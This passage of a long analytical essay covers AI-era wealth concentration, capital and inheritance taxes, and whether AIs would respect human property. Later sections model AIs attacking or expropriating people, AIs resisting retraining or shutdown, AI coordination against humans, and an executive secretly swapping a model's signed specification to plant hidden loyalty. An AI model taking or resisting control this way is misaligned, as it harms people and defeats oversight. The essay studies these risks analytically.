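In the basic model of *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), every household has the same yearly chance p of losing all its assets through a bad investment, a spendthrift heir or other misfortune. A household that loses its assets rebuilds from its wages. Between losses, its wealth (including the value of future wages) grows at a rate of p × α, where α is the capital share after allowing for depreciation. The chance of going t years without a loss is e^(−pt). Among households with the same wage, the fraction with more than w times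 the starting amount is therefore w^(−1/α), and the richest fraction q own q^(1−α) of the group's total wealth.

Automation raises α, which concentrates wealth. With α at 0.2, the richest 1% own 2.5% of all wealth, far less than in the real economy. With α at 0.9 they would own 63%, and as α approached 1 they would own nearly everything. A fuller version of the model, which includes risky investments, comes closer to actual inequality. In that version, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in concentration among top US incomes.

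The model becomes unreliable just before full automation, because a household that loses everything still needs wages to start again. Without wages, the loss of a fortune would break up one concentration of wealth but leave its former owner with nothing to invest. Random losses would then reduce the number of owners instead of letting new people become the richest.

### Whether labour's share would reach zero

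In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that labour's share of income need not fall to zero just because machines can replace workers more easily. That outcome requires either that people have no comparative advantage in anything or that capital grows without limit relative to labour. Capital can grow without limit only if another machine is always worth buying, so a shortage of land or energy could stop it. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, the hardware has to earn more than 33% a year forever for capital to keep growing. If it doesn't, capital might settle at 70% or 80% of income, and people could still earn wages and buy stocks.

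This is a good reason to doubt that better AI will necessarily lead to full automation. But it would not protect people under full automation, because they would have no wages to save.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global progressive tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax, and a government takes 20% of income from capital. Machines then have to earn 6.25% before tax. Owners stop replacing those that earn less, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. Owners still get 5% after tax, so workers bear the tax through lower wages. A worldwide tax would keep owners from avoiding it by moving their machines to another country, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

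That result depends on savers refusing to accept a return below 5%. Moll and colleagues consider this assumption extreme. In their model, people save more when returns rise, but returns can change permanently, so owners could bear part of a tax.

The objection is weaker still once nobody works. If machines earn 20% a year however many there are, a 25% tax on that income leaves their owners with 15%. Owners who would accept 5% keep investing, and they bear the tax because there are no wages to cut. But the tax slows growth. If owners spend 3% of their wealth a year, the economy grows at 17% without the tax, and at 12% with it if the government gives the revenue to people who spend it all. After 50 years, the taxed economy is 289 times its original size instead of about 2,570 times. That is an enormous loss, though even the smaller economy could support everyone in luxury. Albrecht's warning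 matters more for the decades before full automation, when a heavy capital tax might lower the wages of the people it was supposed to help.

### Whether only consumption matters

Many public finance theorists think economists should measure inequality by consumption, not by income or wealth, as Econlib notes in a discussion of Piketty's book. In the two-group example, the thrifty group owns 78% of all wealth after 50 years but consumes slightly less than the other group, because it spends 1% of its wealth while the other group spends 4%. It doesn't consume more until year 55.

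Econlib (2015) describes wealth as the present value of all the consumption it will pay for, whether by its owner, heirs or gift recipients. A 50% tax on all consumption is then equivalent to taking half of everyone's wealth once, but it doesn't penalize people for waiting to spend. On this view, people who reinvest nearly everything do little harm to others and help the economy grow.

But wealth also gives its owners control before they spend any of it. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, hold 50.1% of the general vote. On VoxEU, Auerbach and Hassett, who oppose Piketty's wealth tax, suggest counting political donations as consumption, so that the government could tax both the donation and the campaign's spending. This would make it more expensive to buy influence, but it wouldn't affect an owner's power to decide where a company builds its factories or what it trains its AIs to do.

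For Trammell and Patel, spreading control is presumably the main reason to keep private property after full automation. If only consumption mattered, a state could own all the capital, let AI managers compete, and send everyone an equal payment. Equal consumption therefore doesn't show that ownership is still spread among many people.

### Marx's forecast

Karl Marx also predicted that capital would accumulate in few hands while competition pushed wages down. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower, and more people have political power. They credit markets, because property rights and free contracts made industrial growth possible, and democracy, because voters demanded a welfare state for people who didn't benefit from that growth.

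Goldstein and Salib also argue that early owners rarely keep their dominance. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to the people who can use them best, high prices encourage substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They expect the same forces to apply to resources in space.

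This is better evidence about companies than about personal fortunes. Someone who sells an oil field at a fair price is as rich as before and can buy shares in whatever replaces oil. If a family owned a slice of every company, its wealth would barely change when one company overtook another. Trade therefore doesn't widen ownership by itself, although competition can hurt an owner who invested everything in one firm.

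Marx's forecast about wages failed largely because industry still needed workers, and better machines made those workers more productive. Under full automation, industry would no longer need them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work will become worthless, since people may prefer some services from other people and may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. If it does become worthless, their case rests mostly on democracy. They argue that voters don't want to starve, and that nearly everyone would demand redistribution, instead of just a poor minority. People could also use the redistributed money to buy shares in AI, so tax policy would partly determine how widely people own it.

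### Taxes that could keep ownership wide

Alexander considers it "pretty likely" that voters would intervene. They tolerate large fortunes partly because capitalism drives growth, and he expects them to be less generous towards immortal, unemployed plutocrats. If taxes push the return on wealth (Piketty's r) below the growth rate of the economy (g), a fortune shrinks relative to the economy even if its owner spends nothing. Alexander thinks this would eventually make everyone equal. But people who start with nothing would get assets only if the government gave them some of the revenue, and this all assumes that voters still control taxation.

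Trammell and Patel add that redistribution could become easier because voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

In the two-group example, a yearly tax of 3% on the thrifty group's wealth would cut that wealth's growth from 19% to 16% and freeze the group's share. A higher rate would shrink that share. The economist John Cochrane (2020) objects that taxing returns makes people save less, and that wealth taxes do so much damage for each dollar raised that most of Europe has abandoned substantial ones. In *Final Response*, Saez and Zucman note that Norway, Spain and Switzerland still have them. Trammell and Patel accept that the damage would be greater after full automation, when growth depends on saving, but they see no other way to keep capital itself from concentrating.

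**Inheritance.** Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they saved for their own old age and didn't live to spend, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than a yearly wealth tax does. To cancel the thrifty group's lead, the government would have to take about 54% of its wealth every 30 years. The government would have to take 87% if owners lived long enough to pass on their wealth only every 80 years, and it would collect nothing from an owner who never died.

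**Consumption.** *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) finds that consumption taxes may become a main source of revenue once AI displaces human labour. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood would tax final services, such as a household's AI tutor, but not productive capital, such as a factory's AI engineer. A flat consumption tax would not discourage saving, and the government could divide the revenue equally. But Trammell and Patel point out that ownership would still become completely concentrated in the long run. In the two-group example, the thrifty group would initially pay a quarter as much tax as the other group. A progressive rate would help, but rich people could postpone their spending until a government lowered the rate.

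This tax also depends on people doing most of the consuming. If autonomous AIs took a growing share of resources for themselves, taxing human consumption could raise too little to fund the state. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such AIs as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Taxing more now leaves less to grow and be taxed later, so the right rate depends on how much people value the future.

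**Natural resources.** Landowners can't move their land abroad, and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount that exists. But natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, so in an economy where wealth earns 20% a year, taking all of that income would raise about 1% of total wealth a year. A higher tax would make land worthless to its owners. Natural resources' share of income could eventually rise towards 100% if machines filled the available space, but Trammell and Patel think that could take a long time.

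| Tax | Effect on the two-group example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 3% a year on the thrifty group freezes its share | Reduces saving and growth |
| Inheritance | 54% every 30 years cancels its lead | Depends on owners dying |
| Consumption, at a flat rate | Pays for equal incomes, but ownership still concentrates | Leaves control with the biggest savers |
| Natural resources | Raises about 1% of all wealth a year | Too small to offset the difference in saving |

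Trammell and Patel also consider requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. Making the thrifty group spend 4% of its wealth a year would hold its share of total wealth constant, but much of the extra spending might be waste. A tax that gave the same money to people who own no shares would do more good.

All taxes on capital are harder to collect if owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, it takes about eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At 20% it takes a little over two years, and at 100% less than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and some might operate in international waters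 or space.

Governments can pressure tax havens today. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But most havens have small economies because they have few people. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. AI might help governments detect cheating and make binding promises to one another, though Trammell and Patel call this a "tenuous hope".

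Even a successful agreement might redistribute wealth only within each country. Poor countries could no longer catch up by giving their workers better equipment, so incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Natural resources would help some poor countries, but foreigners own much of this wealth, including about half of South Africa's. A country that began with a hundredth of America's capital per person would stay at about a hundredth of America's income per person unless it received transfers from abroad.

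## Whether AIs would have their own reasons to respect human property

Taxes and trusts can keep ownership widespread only while the AIs that run the economy treat human property claims as binding. Developers may train them to do so, but the training could fail, or the AIs' values could drift as they build their successors. Even then, AIs that cared nothing for people might leave human property alone out of self-interest, if they would lose more than they gained by taking it.

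### The fear of being next

All the property in Alaska, apart from federal land, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and seize their property, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi says they don't do this partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would start to wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their restaurant tomorrow have little reason to clean it today, so residents of the other states would soon find less to buy. They would also gain only about $3,000 each from the seizure.

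Assadi's evidence for the damage is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalize industry and end private trade. In an interview on episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after losing heavily in a world war, so the policy can't explain the whole collapse.

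Assadi expects a future economy to contain many kinds of AI with different abilities. Suppose people produce nothing, the weakest AIs do simple jobs, and stronger ones do the rest. If the strong AIs take human property because people are useless, the weak AIs can predict that their own savings will be taken once newer models make them useless too, and they can plan for that loss. Even AIs that expect to always be the strongest could suffer, because weaker AIs might stop working for them at the old wages, which Assadi calls a sort of general strike.

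Assadi thinks secure property is a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect others to. The argument doesn't require AIs to share a human instinct for property. Assadi doubts that people have one, since hunter-gatherers often force skilled hunters to share their kills and sometimes murder those who refuse.

His argument depends on five premises:

1. AIs own property, or expect to.
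2. There are many AIs, and none can take over alone.
3. Many of them expect to become obsolete, or depend on others that do.
4. They can't cheaply switch to a rule that protects AIs and leaves people out.
5. They have no particular hatred of people.

Lawmakers could bring about the first of these. An AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose in a revolt, so letting AIs own savings could give them a reason to avoid one. Even an AI that wanted only to fill the world with paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. That might get it more paperclips than a war would if several rivals could stop it from seizing everything. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if governments follow his advice and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, and Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to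 AI developers.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that companies would build only AIs that wanted to repay them, so they would have a commercial reason to solve alignment. If nobody could train such AIs, companies would stop building AIs, so the policy would pause development only when alignment is hard. As a compromise, the law could let the company keep a share of the AI's earnings.

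Filan replied that if a company could make an AI hand over its wages, it could probably make the AI do anything else, and people wouldn't need this protection. Assadi agrees about the first AIs, which he expects to be easy to align, but wants the property system in place for later ones whose values have drifted.

### Giving AIs a stake

Dwarkesh Patel, who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, makes a similar case with less game theory. He points out that dividends and public payments require AIs to keep obeying human law, and he thinks the AIs will do so only if it is in their interest. If Peru wanted something from China, it would negotiate a deal with rewards for keeping it and penalties for breaking it, rather than try to make every future Chinese leader fall in love with Peru.

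Patel compares people after automation to American pensioners, and AIs to the workers taxed to support them. Workers with six-figure salaries give up roughly 20% of their income to support old people, including millionaires they have never met. These workers pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, but they might leave if the rate were 99%. Patel therefore wants governments to tax AIs moderately, honour contracts with them and avoid treating them cruelly.

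People also start with a lot of leverage because they own the chips, factories and power contracts. AIs could try to build a separate civilization in the desert, but Patel expects them to lose out to AIs that stay and lease what they need from people. This gives the first capable AIs a good reason to cooperate, but that reason weakens as AIs build or buy their own factories, and it may be gone by the time of full automation.

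The comparison with pensioners also overlooks that workers support them partly because pensioners vote and because workers expect to grow old. An AI might expect to become obsolete, as Assadi argues, but it won't expect to become human. A reader of Patel's essay, citing Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment, adds that groups that lost all their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, have rarely kept their political power. If so, the state could stop protecting human owners, and AIs wouldn't need to steal anything.

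### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ somewhat from the company's, the company will want to retrain it or shut it down, and the AI has a reason to resist. Each side can attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the choice with these payoffs:

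| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring people. If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring people. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever people do, and it is also better for people whatever the AIs do. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

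A law that only banned companies from deleting AIs wouldn't reliably prevent the conflict. People would still make AIs work for them but treat them somewhat better, in effect giving them part of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack yields. The AIs would obey only if they got more than 1,000, and people would prefer this to leaving the AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000, so the total has to exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999, no such division would exist, yet both sides would still prefer to attack. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because people would gain by breaking it.

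A peace treaty has a similar weakness, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should have the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their example, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than either could get by attacking.

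They leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones, and expect that including it would only increase the number of trades needed. This is true only for low discount rates. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, trading forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would attack no matter how long trade could last. Trades that grew with the economy would make peace more attractive, but an AI that could invest stolen assets at a high return would have a reason to discount heavily.

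Trade also leaves two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual attack, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Suppose long-run trade is worth 6,000 to an AI. If it puts the chance of human cooperation at q, it expects 6,000q from trading and 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q) from attacking, so trading is better only if q is above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, q only needs to be above one sixth. Salib and Goldstein think AI rights would also help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

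The model fits the years before full automation much better than the years after it. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would "generate no human safety" once people had nothing to offer. AIs might still buy land or chips from people, but only until they had bought all they wanted. After that, people would need a comparative advantage in some kind of work to have anything to trade. They might keep one if AIs were short of chips, which people don't need to survive. If AIs were short of energy instead, people might not keep one, because every person AIs employed would use up some of that energy.

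Under full automation, people by definition no longer have such work, so the gain from each trade in labour is zero and no number of trades adds up to 5,000. Assadi's argument is meant to work even then, because it relies on an AI's relations with other AIs to restrain it, not on anything the AI buys from people.

### When it pays to respect the first holder

Animals often leave a territory to whoever got there first, even when the newcomer is just as strong. Biologists explain this with the Hawk-Dove game. It has the same structure as the game of chicken, which Salib and Goldstein mention as another way to model conflict between people and AIs.

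Two equally strong animals want a territory worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury is a loss of C. A Dove makes threats but retreats if attacked. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each expects (V − C)/2. Two Doves each get the territory half the time, so each expects V/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing.

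Now suppose every animal fights like a Hawk for territory it already holds and acts like a Dove on anyone else's. No fights occur. If each animal is the holder in half its encounters, it expects V/2. A lone Hawk among them would fight a holder half the time and drive off an intruder the other half, so it would expect

½ × (V − C)/2 + ½ × V = 3V/4 − C/4.

In a population of animals that respect the first holder of a territory, each expects V/2, where V is the territory's value. A lone Hawk would expect less than this exactly when C, the harm from an injury, is greater than V. A lone Dove would expect only V/4. With V = 10 and C = 30, an animal that respects the first holder expects 5, a Hawk expects 0 and a Dove expects 2.5. Respect for the first holder is therefore stable when an injury does more harm than the territory is worth, even if no animal has any idea of justice.

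The result depends on equal strength. If an attacker has a probability p of winning, it expects

pV − (1 − p)C.

With the same V and C, the attacker's expected payoff is 5 − 15 = −10 when p is 0.5, zero when p is 0.75, and 9.9 − 0.3 = +9.6 when p is 0.99. Only a penalty from third parties can deter an attack on a holder this much weaker, and it has to be larger than 9.6. If the attacker has a 50% chance of suffering the penalty, it has to be larger than 19.2. The holder would also lose 29.6 on average by fighting, so a sensible one would surrender, and the attacker would get the full 10 without a fight.

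People could make seizing their property less attractive to AIs by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would wreck resources AIs value if the AIs took over. But with these numbers, people would have to destroy about 97% of the prize to make an attack with a 99% chance of success unprofitable. They would also have to convince the AIs that they would carry out the threat, even though many people would starve as a result.

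Assadi's argument is best understood as explaining where the third-party penalty comes from. Other AIs would charge the attacker more for their work, refuse to invest with it or combine against it. The penalty might work well on Earth, where other AIs would know about a theft within seconds, but it would work badly for the galaxies some people hope to own. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years.

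### One AI, or many that act as one

In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen regards property rights as "entries in government databases" that the powerful already ignore when it suits them. He asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that could either keep the universe for itself or give it to people, obey them, and perhaps let them replace it one day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, calls the assumption that property rights will survive "huge, bizarre, and unflagged".

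Assadi agrees with them about the case where there is only one superintelligence. An AI that could kill everyone and build whatever it needed by itself would have no rivals to alarm or workers to lose. He therefore bases his case on a single superintelligence being unlikely, and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, at 5–10%.

Assadi's estimate depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, improvement keeps accelerating because better AIs do more research, and if r is below 1, improvement fizzles out. Assadi thinks r for recent AI is about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but the available estimates are very noisy. He lowers the odds of an explosion because past gains came with more chips and data, and an explosion would happen too quickly for anyone to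 build many more chips.

He also expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. His examples were models from late 2025 that could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. AI agents have since become much better at everyday computer work, so this unevenness is now a weaker reason to expect a long period in which humans and AIs both work.

Even a slow transition might not produce many independent AIs. A developer can run millions of copies of one model, and Salib and Goldstein note that if the copies share goals and can coordinate, they should be treated as a single decision-maker. A billion AI workers might then amount to only four or five decision-makers. If one of them had most of the computing power, it would have little reason to fear a strike by the others. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to reproduce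 without oversight.

### A rule that protects only AIs

Lermen accepts that AIs might agree to respect one another's property to avoid losses from fighting. He sees no reason for them to extend that respect to people, who would not be parties to the agreement. People, similarly, don't respect the territory that dogs mark by urinating on trees.

The Hawk-Dove game gives this objection some support. Animals could also avoid fights by always letting the newcomer win, and that rule is stable under the same condition, C greater than V. Any difference that both sides can see can serve as the basis for such a rule. AIs could settle on "respect the first holder", but they could also settle on "respect the first holder unless it is human". The second rule would be easy to apply, since AIs are unlikely to mistake a human for an AI.

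Assadi replies that the AIs can't be sure what lesson others will draw from the robbery. The robbers may say they are robbing humans, but an ageing AI may conclude that they are robbing owners who no longer work. He also asks why the line should fall between AIs and people rather than between two kinds of AI, or between mixed groups of both. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the line between AIs and people more obvious, because it would give all AIs a shared grievance.

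A calculation shows how large a risk AIs would have to fear for his argument to hold. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth. If AIs seized it and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − h). Suppose the seizure also gave each AI an extra chance e of later losing everything. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would gain if (1 − e) ÷ (1 − h) were above 1, that is, if e were below h. If people owned half of everything, such an AI would join the seizure unless it thought the extra risk was at least 50%. If they owned 1%, an extra risk of just over 1% would deter it.

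Filan doubted that the most capable AIs would worry even that much. He imagined top AIs that did 60% of all work and would never become obsolete, with weaker AIs doing the other 40%. If the weaker AIs threatened to strike, the top AIs could seize their computers and run more copies of themselves. If the rest of the United States seized Alaska, it couldn't fill the state with copies of its best workers, so the top AIs would gain more from conquest than people usually do. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could destroy theirs before the top AIs could use them. Small, cheap AIs may also remain the best choice for simple jobs, so the top AIs would have to build them again.

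Filan also pressed Assadi about animals, saying that people could spare pigs to set a good example for AIs that may one day be stronger than people, but hardly anyone does. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas every AI will know that more capable ones are coming. He added that people can't bargain with animals, and that if ants understood wages, someone would pay them to clean the insides of pipes. That explains why people don't trade with ants, but it doesn't help much with pigs, because people can leave a pig alone without bargaining with it. Filan believes that only a minority of AI safety researchers are vegetarian, even though they do think about future AIs.

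### A sudden gain in coordination

If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and they could divide up human assets without starting a panic. They might achieve this coordination by reading each other's code, or by simulating a potential partner in a thousand situations to see whether it ever cheats. They might also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI whose only purpose is to enforce their agreement.

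Assadi thinks AIs will coordinate better than people do, but far from perfectly. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or can't commit themselves in advance. An AI's neural network is opaque even to the AI, so sharing the network doesn't prove what the AI will do. One party could hide a back door in the treaty bot, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the bot for one.

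Filan worries about a jump in the ability to cooperate as large as the invention of language, since it would be a strange coincidence if people already had every important tool for cooperating. Assadi replies that this jump might never happen, and that if it does, some AIs will probably miss it and fear those that didn't. Assadi also suggests that people might upgrade themselves enough to take part. And great differences in sophistication don't always lead to theft, since Amazon leaves a man selling ice cream on the beach alone even though he couldn't understand how the company works.

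The ice cream seller is a weaker example than it looks, because police and courts protect him, and neither he nor Amazon's managers control the government they both live under. Amazon's restraint would be much better evidence for Assadi's view if Amazon also supplied the police and the judges.

### Taking only part

Most of Assadi's examples concern total expropriation, which even conquerors have rarely found worthwhile. Filan asked about the much more common case in which the stronger side takes a lot but not everything. Assadi accepts that this can be economically rational, and he pictures a future with wars and revolutions in which some owners lose their property.

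Salib and Goldstein use an example that shows how much people could lose without a war. A war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect 40% from fighting, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. But if the AIs had a 99% chance of winning, they would expect 79.2% from a war and people would expect 0.8%. People who owned half of everything would then be better off accepting 2% than fighting, even though they would lose 96% of their property.

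AIs could also take amounts too small to alarm anyone. A 2% yearly charge on owners who did no work would leave them with about 36% of their assets after 50 years, before counting any returns. Weak AIs that expected to retire would have some reason to object, but much less than if the strong ones took everything at once. Filan raised the opposite danger, that a single theft could start a chain reaction by giving everyone else less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs each had an independent 0.5% chance of stealing when no other AI had, the chance of at least one theft would be about 39%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that the AIs would police one another.

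Lermen doubts that AIs would need to break the law, since a superhuman AI could persuade people to sign everything away, as the fund's AI did with the nurse in the earlier case. Assadi's argument would not protect people from this, because persuading them to sell sets no precedent for theft. Other AIs might even welcome the sales as proof that title was secure.

### If AIs lawfully own most things

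Assadi expects AIs to end up controlling most property whatever people do, because they will be better workers, earn higher wages and invest the money. He considers this compatible with success, since people could live very well on land, bonds and company shares without working.

But it would change what those shares were worth. The usual forecast that owners will receive nearly all income assumes that AIs are property, so their earnings go to the companies that own them. If AIs owned themselves, they could keep their wages. People could still own chip factories, data centres and AI developers, but a developer's profits would depend on its AIs agreeing to share what they earned. Competition might limit the owners' loss. Where anyone can cheaply run another copy of an AI worker, its wage should fall towards the cost of running it. Much of that cost is rent for chips and power, which people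 would own at first.

Even modest wages for AIs would shift ownership to them quickly. Suppose all wealth earns 20% a year, and people spend 4% of their wealth a year while AIs spend 1% of theirs. AIs start with no wealth, but each year they earn and save wages equal to 5% of all wealth. They would own half of all wealth after about 15 years and nine-tenths after about 41. By then people would own only a tenth, but their wealth would have grown about 440-fold.

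By the earlier calculation, a smaller human share also makes theft less tempting, since AIs would risk the whole property system to gain less. People who wanted to be safe might therefore prefer to own a small part of a huge economy. This arrangement would be less safe for those with the smallest holdings. If AIs bid up the price of energy and land faster than human wealth grew, some people could no longer afford food or heating, even though nobody had taken anything from them.

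People would also lose control, because AIs with nine-tenths of the shares could elect company boards and decide what to build unless the law withheld their votes. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights. They note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts without a vote, because governments that taxed them to ruin would lose the benefits of trade. Human voters might keep the power to tax AIs in the same way, and the AIs would then have to trust people not to take too much. Patel's warning about a 99% tax applies here too, but by then the AIs being taxed would run the factories, the banks and possibly the army.

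In an intermediate arrangement, AIs would manage property that people still legally own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. Like other companies, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners would give a manager AI a secure digital certificate, and an action would be legally valid only if the certificate accompanied it. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to rent a warehouse but not to sell one.

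The main purpose of the A-corp is to establish which AI did what. One AI can split into 17 copies, hire other AIs and delete them all an hour later, so a court may have nobody to hold responsible. With certificates, the court could trace each action to a company and its human owners. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AIs in charge of a company to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others would waste its resources. Each A-corp would then behave like a single agent, and a court could deter it by threatening to confiscate its assets.

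An A-corp is better for human owners than an AI that owns itself, because its profits legally belong to people. It would also give the AIs some of the stake that Assadi wants them to have, because they would need the company's assets to pursue their goals. But the people who owned the company still would not control it. If the manager reinvested every dollar instead of paying dividends, the owners could dismiss the manager only if the AIs running the certificate system recognized their decision.

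Neither arrangement gives anything to people who start without claims. They might be better off with an AI that really cared about people, since, as Lermen notes, such an AI would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. If the AIs were self-interested, the best hope for people without claims would be a tax on the AIs' income, low enough that the AIs would rather pay it than rebel.

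## Whether the people who control the AIs could set the structure aside

Even if the AIs do exactly what their developers train them to do, owners still face the risk of capture, in which a small group gains control of the AIs that should be enforcing everyone's claims. A chief executive, a few engineers or a president could change what the AIs obey, and all ownership of shares and land in the country would then depend on that group's goodwill.

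Most owners could do nothing to stop the people who control the AIs from setting the structure aside. Shareholders elect directors (though Anthropic's public shareholders can't choose most of theirs) and citizens elect legislators, but neither group can intervene directly in a training run. One critic of the property argument thinks it rests on an unstated assumption that developers would align their AIs to the wishes of all the company's shareholders in proportion to their shares. The critic finds it somewhat plausible that developers will achieve intent alignment. But the people who write the specification would be the first to benefit from it, and most shareholders would have no direct influence on the AIs while they were becoming superintelligent. Any property rights that survived would do so because those insiders chose to allow them, or because rival groups strong enough to hurt each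 other had reached a truce.

### Whether one person could do it secretly

Scott Alexander doubts that a chief executive could do this alone. The published specifications don't tell an AI to follow the chief executive's every order, and a new specification that did would have to overcome objections from the safety team, the shareholders and the government. The executive would have to dismiss the safety team without anyone asking why. The replacements would have to be loyal and extremely good at the work, since a mistake could destroy the world. They would then spend months changing every important model.

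Timing is also a problem. An executive who starts early has to work for years with a weaker team, any member of which might talk. If the executive starts late, the government will be watching the company as closely as it watches foreign rivals. The plan also works only if the company is so far ahead that no other company or country can stop it. Alexander compares this to a more familiar business, asking how the head of a hospital who disliked 1% of the patients would get the staff to poison them. The comparison is a little too comforting, because the bodies would be evidence of a poisoning, whereas very few people could find a hidden loyalty in a neural network.

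Critics reply that the executive doesn't have to fool the whole company. Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in key posts, and one critic thinks the head of an AI developer probably has more control over appointments than Stalin did. Alexander answers that many people did speak up about Stalin, who could have them killed. OpenAI's safety staff, by contrast, have repeatedly quit, publicly criticised their chief executive and founded competitors.

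Employees of AI developers are willing to complain. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that these workers asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down, which their employers' investors would be unlikely to want. But joining 1,200 colleagues in a public appeal takes less courage than exposing a secret alone. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against a board that had the legal right to dismiss him, which also counts against Alexander's view.

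A secret change is much harder to hide when more people have to stay silent. If 50 people are involved and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is only about an 8% chance that all of them keep quiet. If the executive first fills those posts with loyalists who each have a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the figure rises to 78%. If AIs instead do most of the work and only five ordinary employees need to know, each with the original 5% chance of reporting it, the figure is 77%. Alexander accepts that an executive could wait until AIs do most of the safety work, but he thinks such plans require implausible assumptions about who has which permissions.

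An executive might also break the plan into steps that each look harmless. One reader imagines a company that defines its specification as the latest document signed with the company's cryptographic key and published at a web address. This sounds like good security. The executive keeps a copy of the key and, for some unrelated reason, the ability to restore the website from a backup. At the last moment, the executive signs a new specification, restores a "backup" that contains it, and tells the AI that the rules have changed.

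If an AI's specification already requires it to obey the chief executive, the executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. An AI that follows the law might not object, because the order might well be legal. But Alexander, who isn't a lawyer, guesses that a secret plan with a real chance of success would count as conspiracy to commit treason. Legislators could remove the doubt by making it a crime to give an AI a hidden loyalty.

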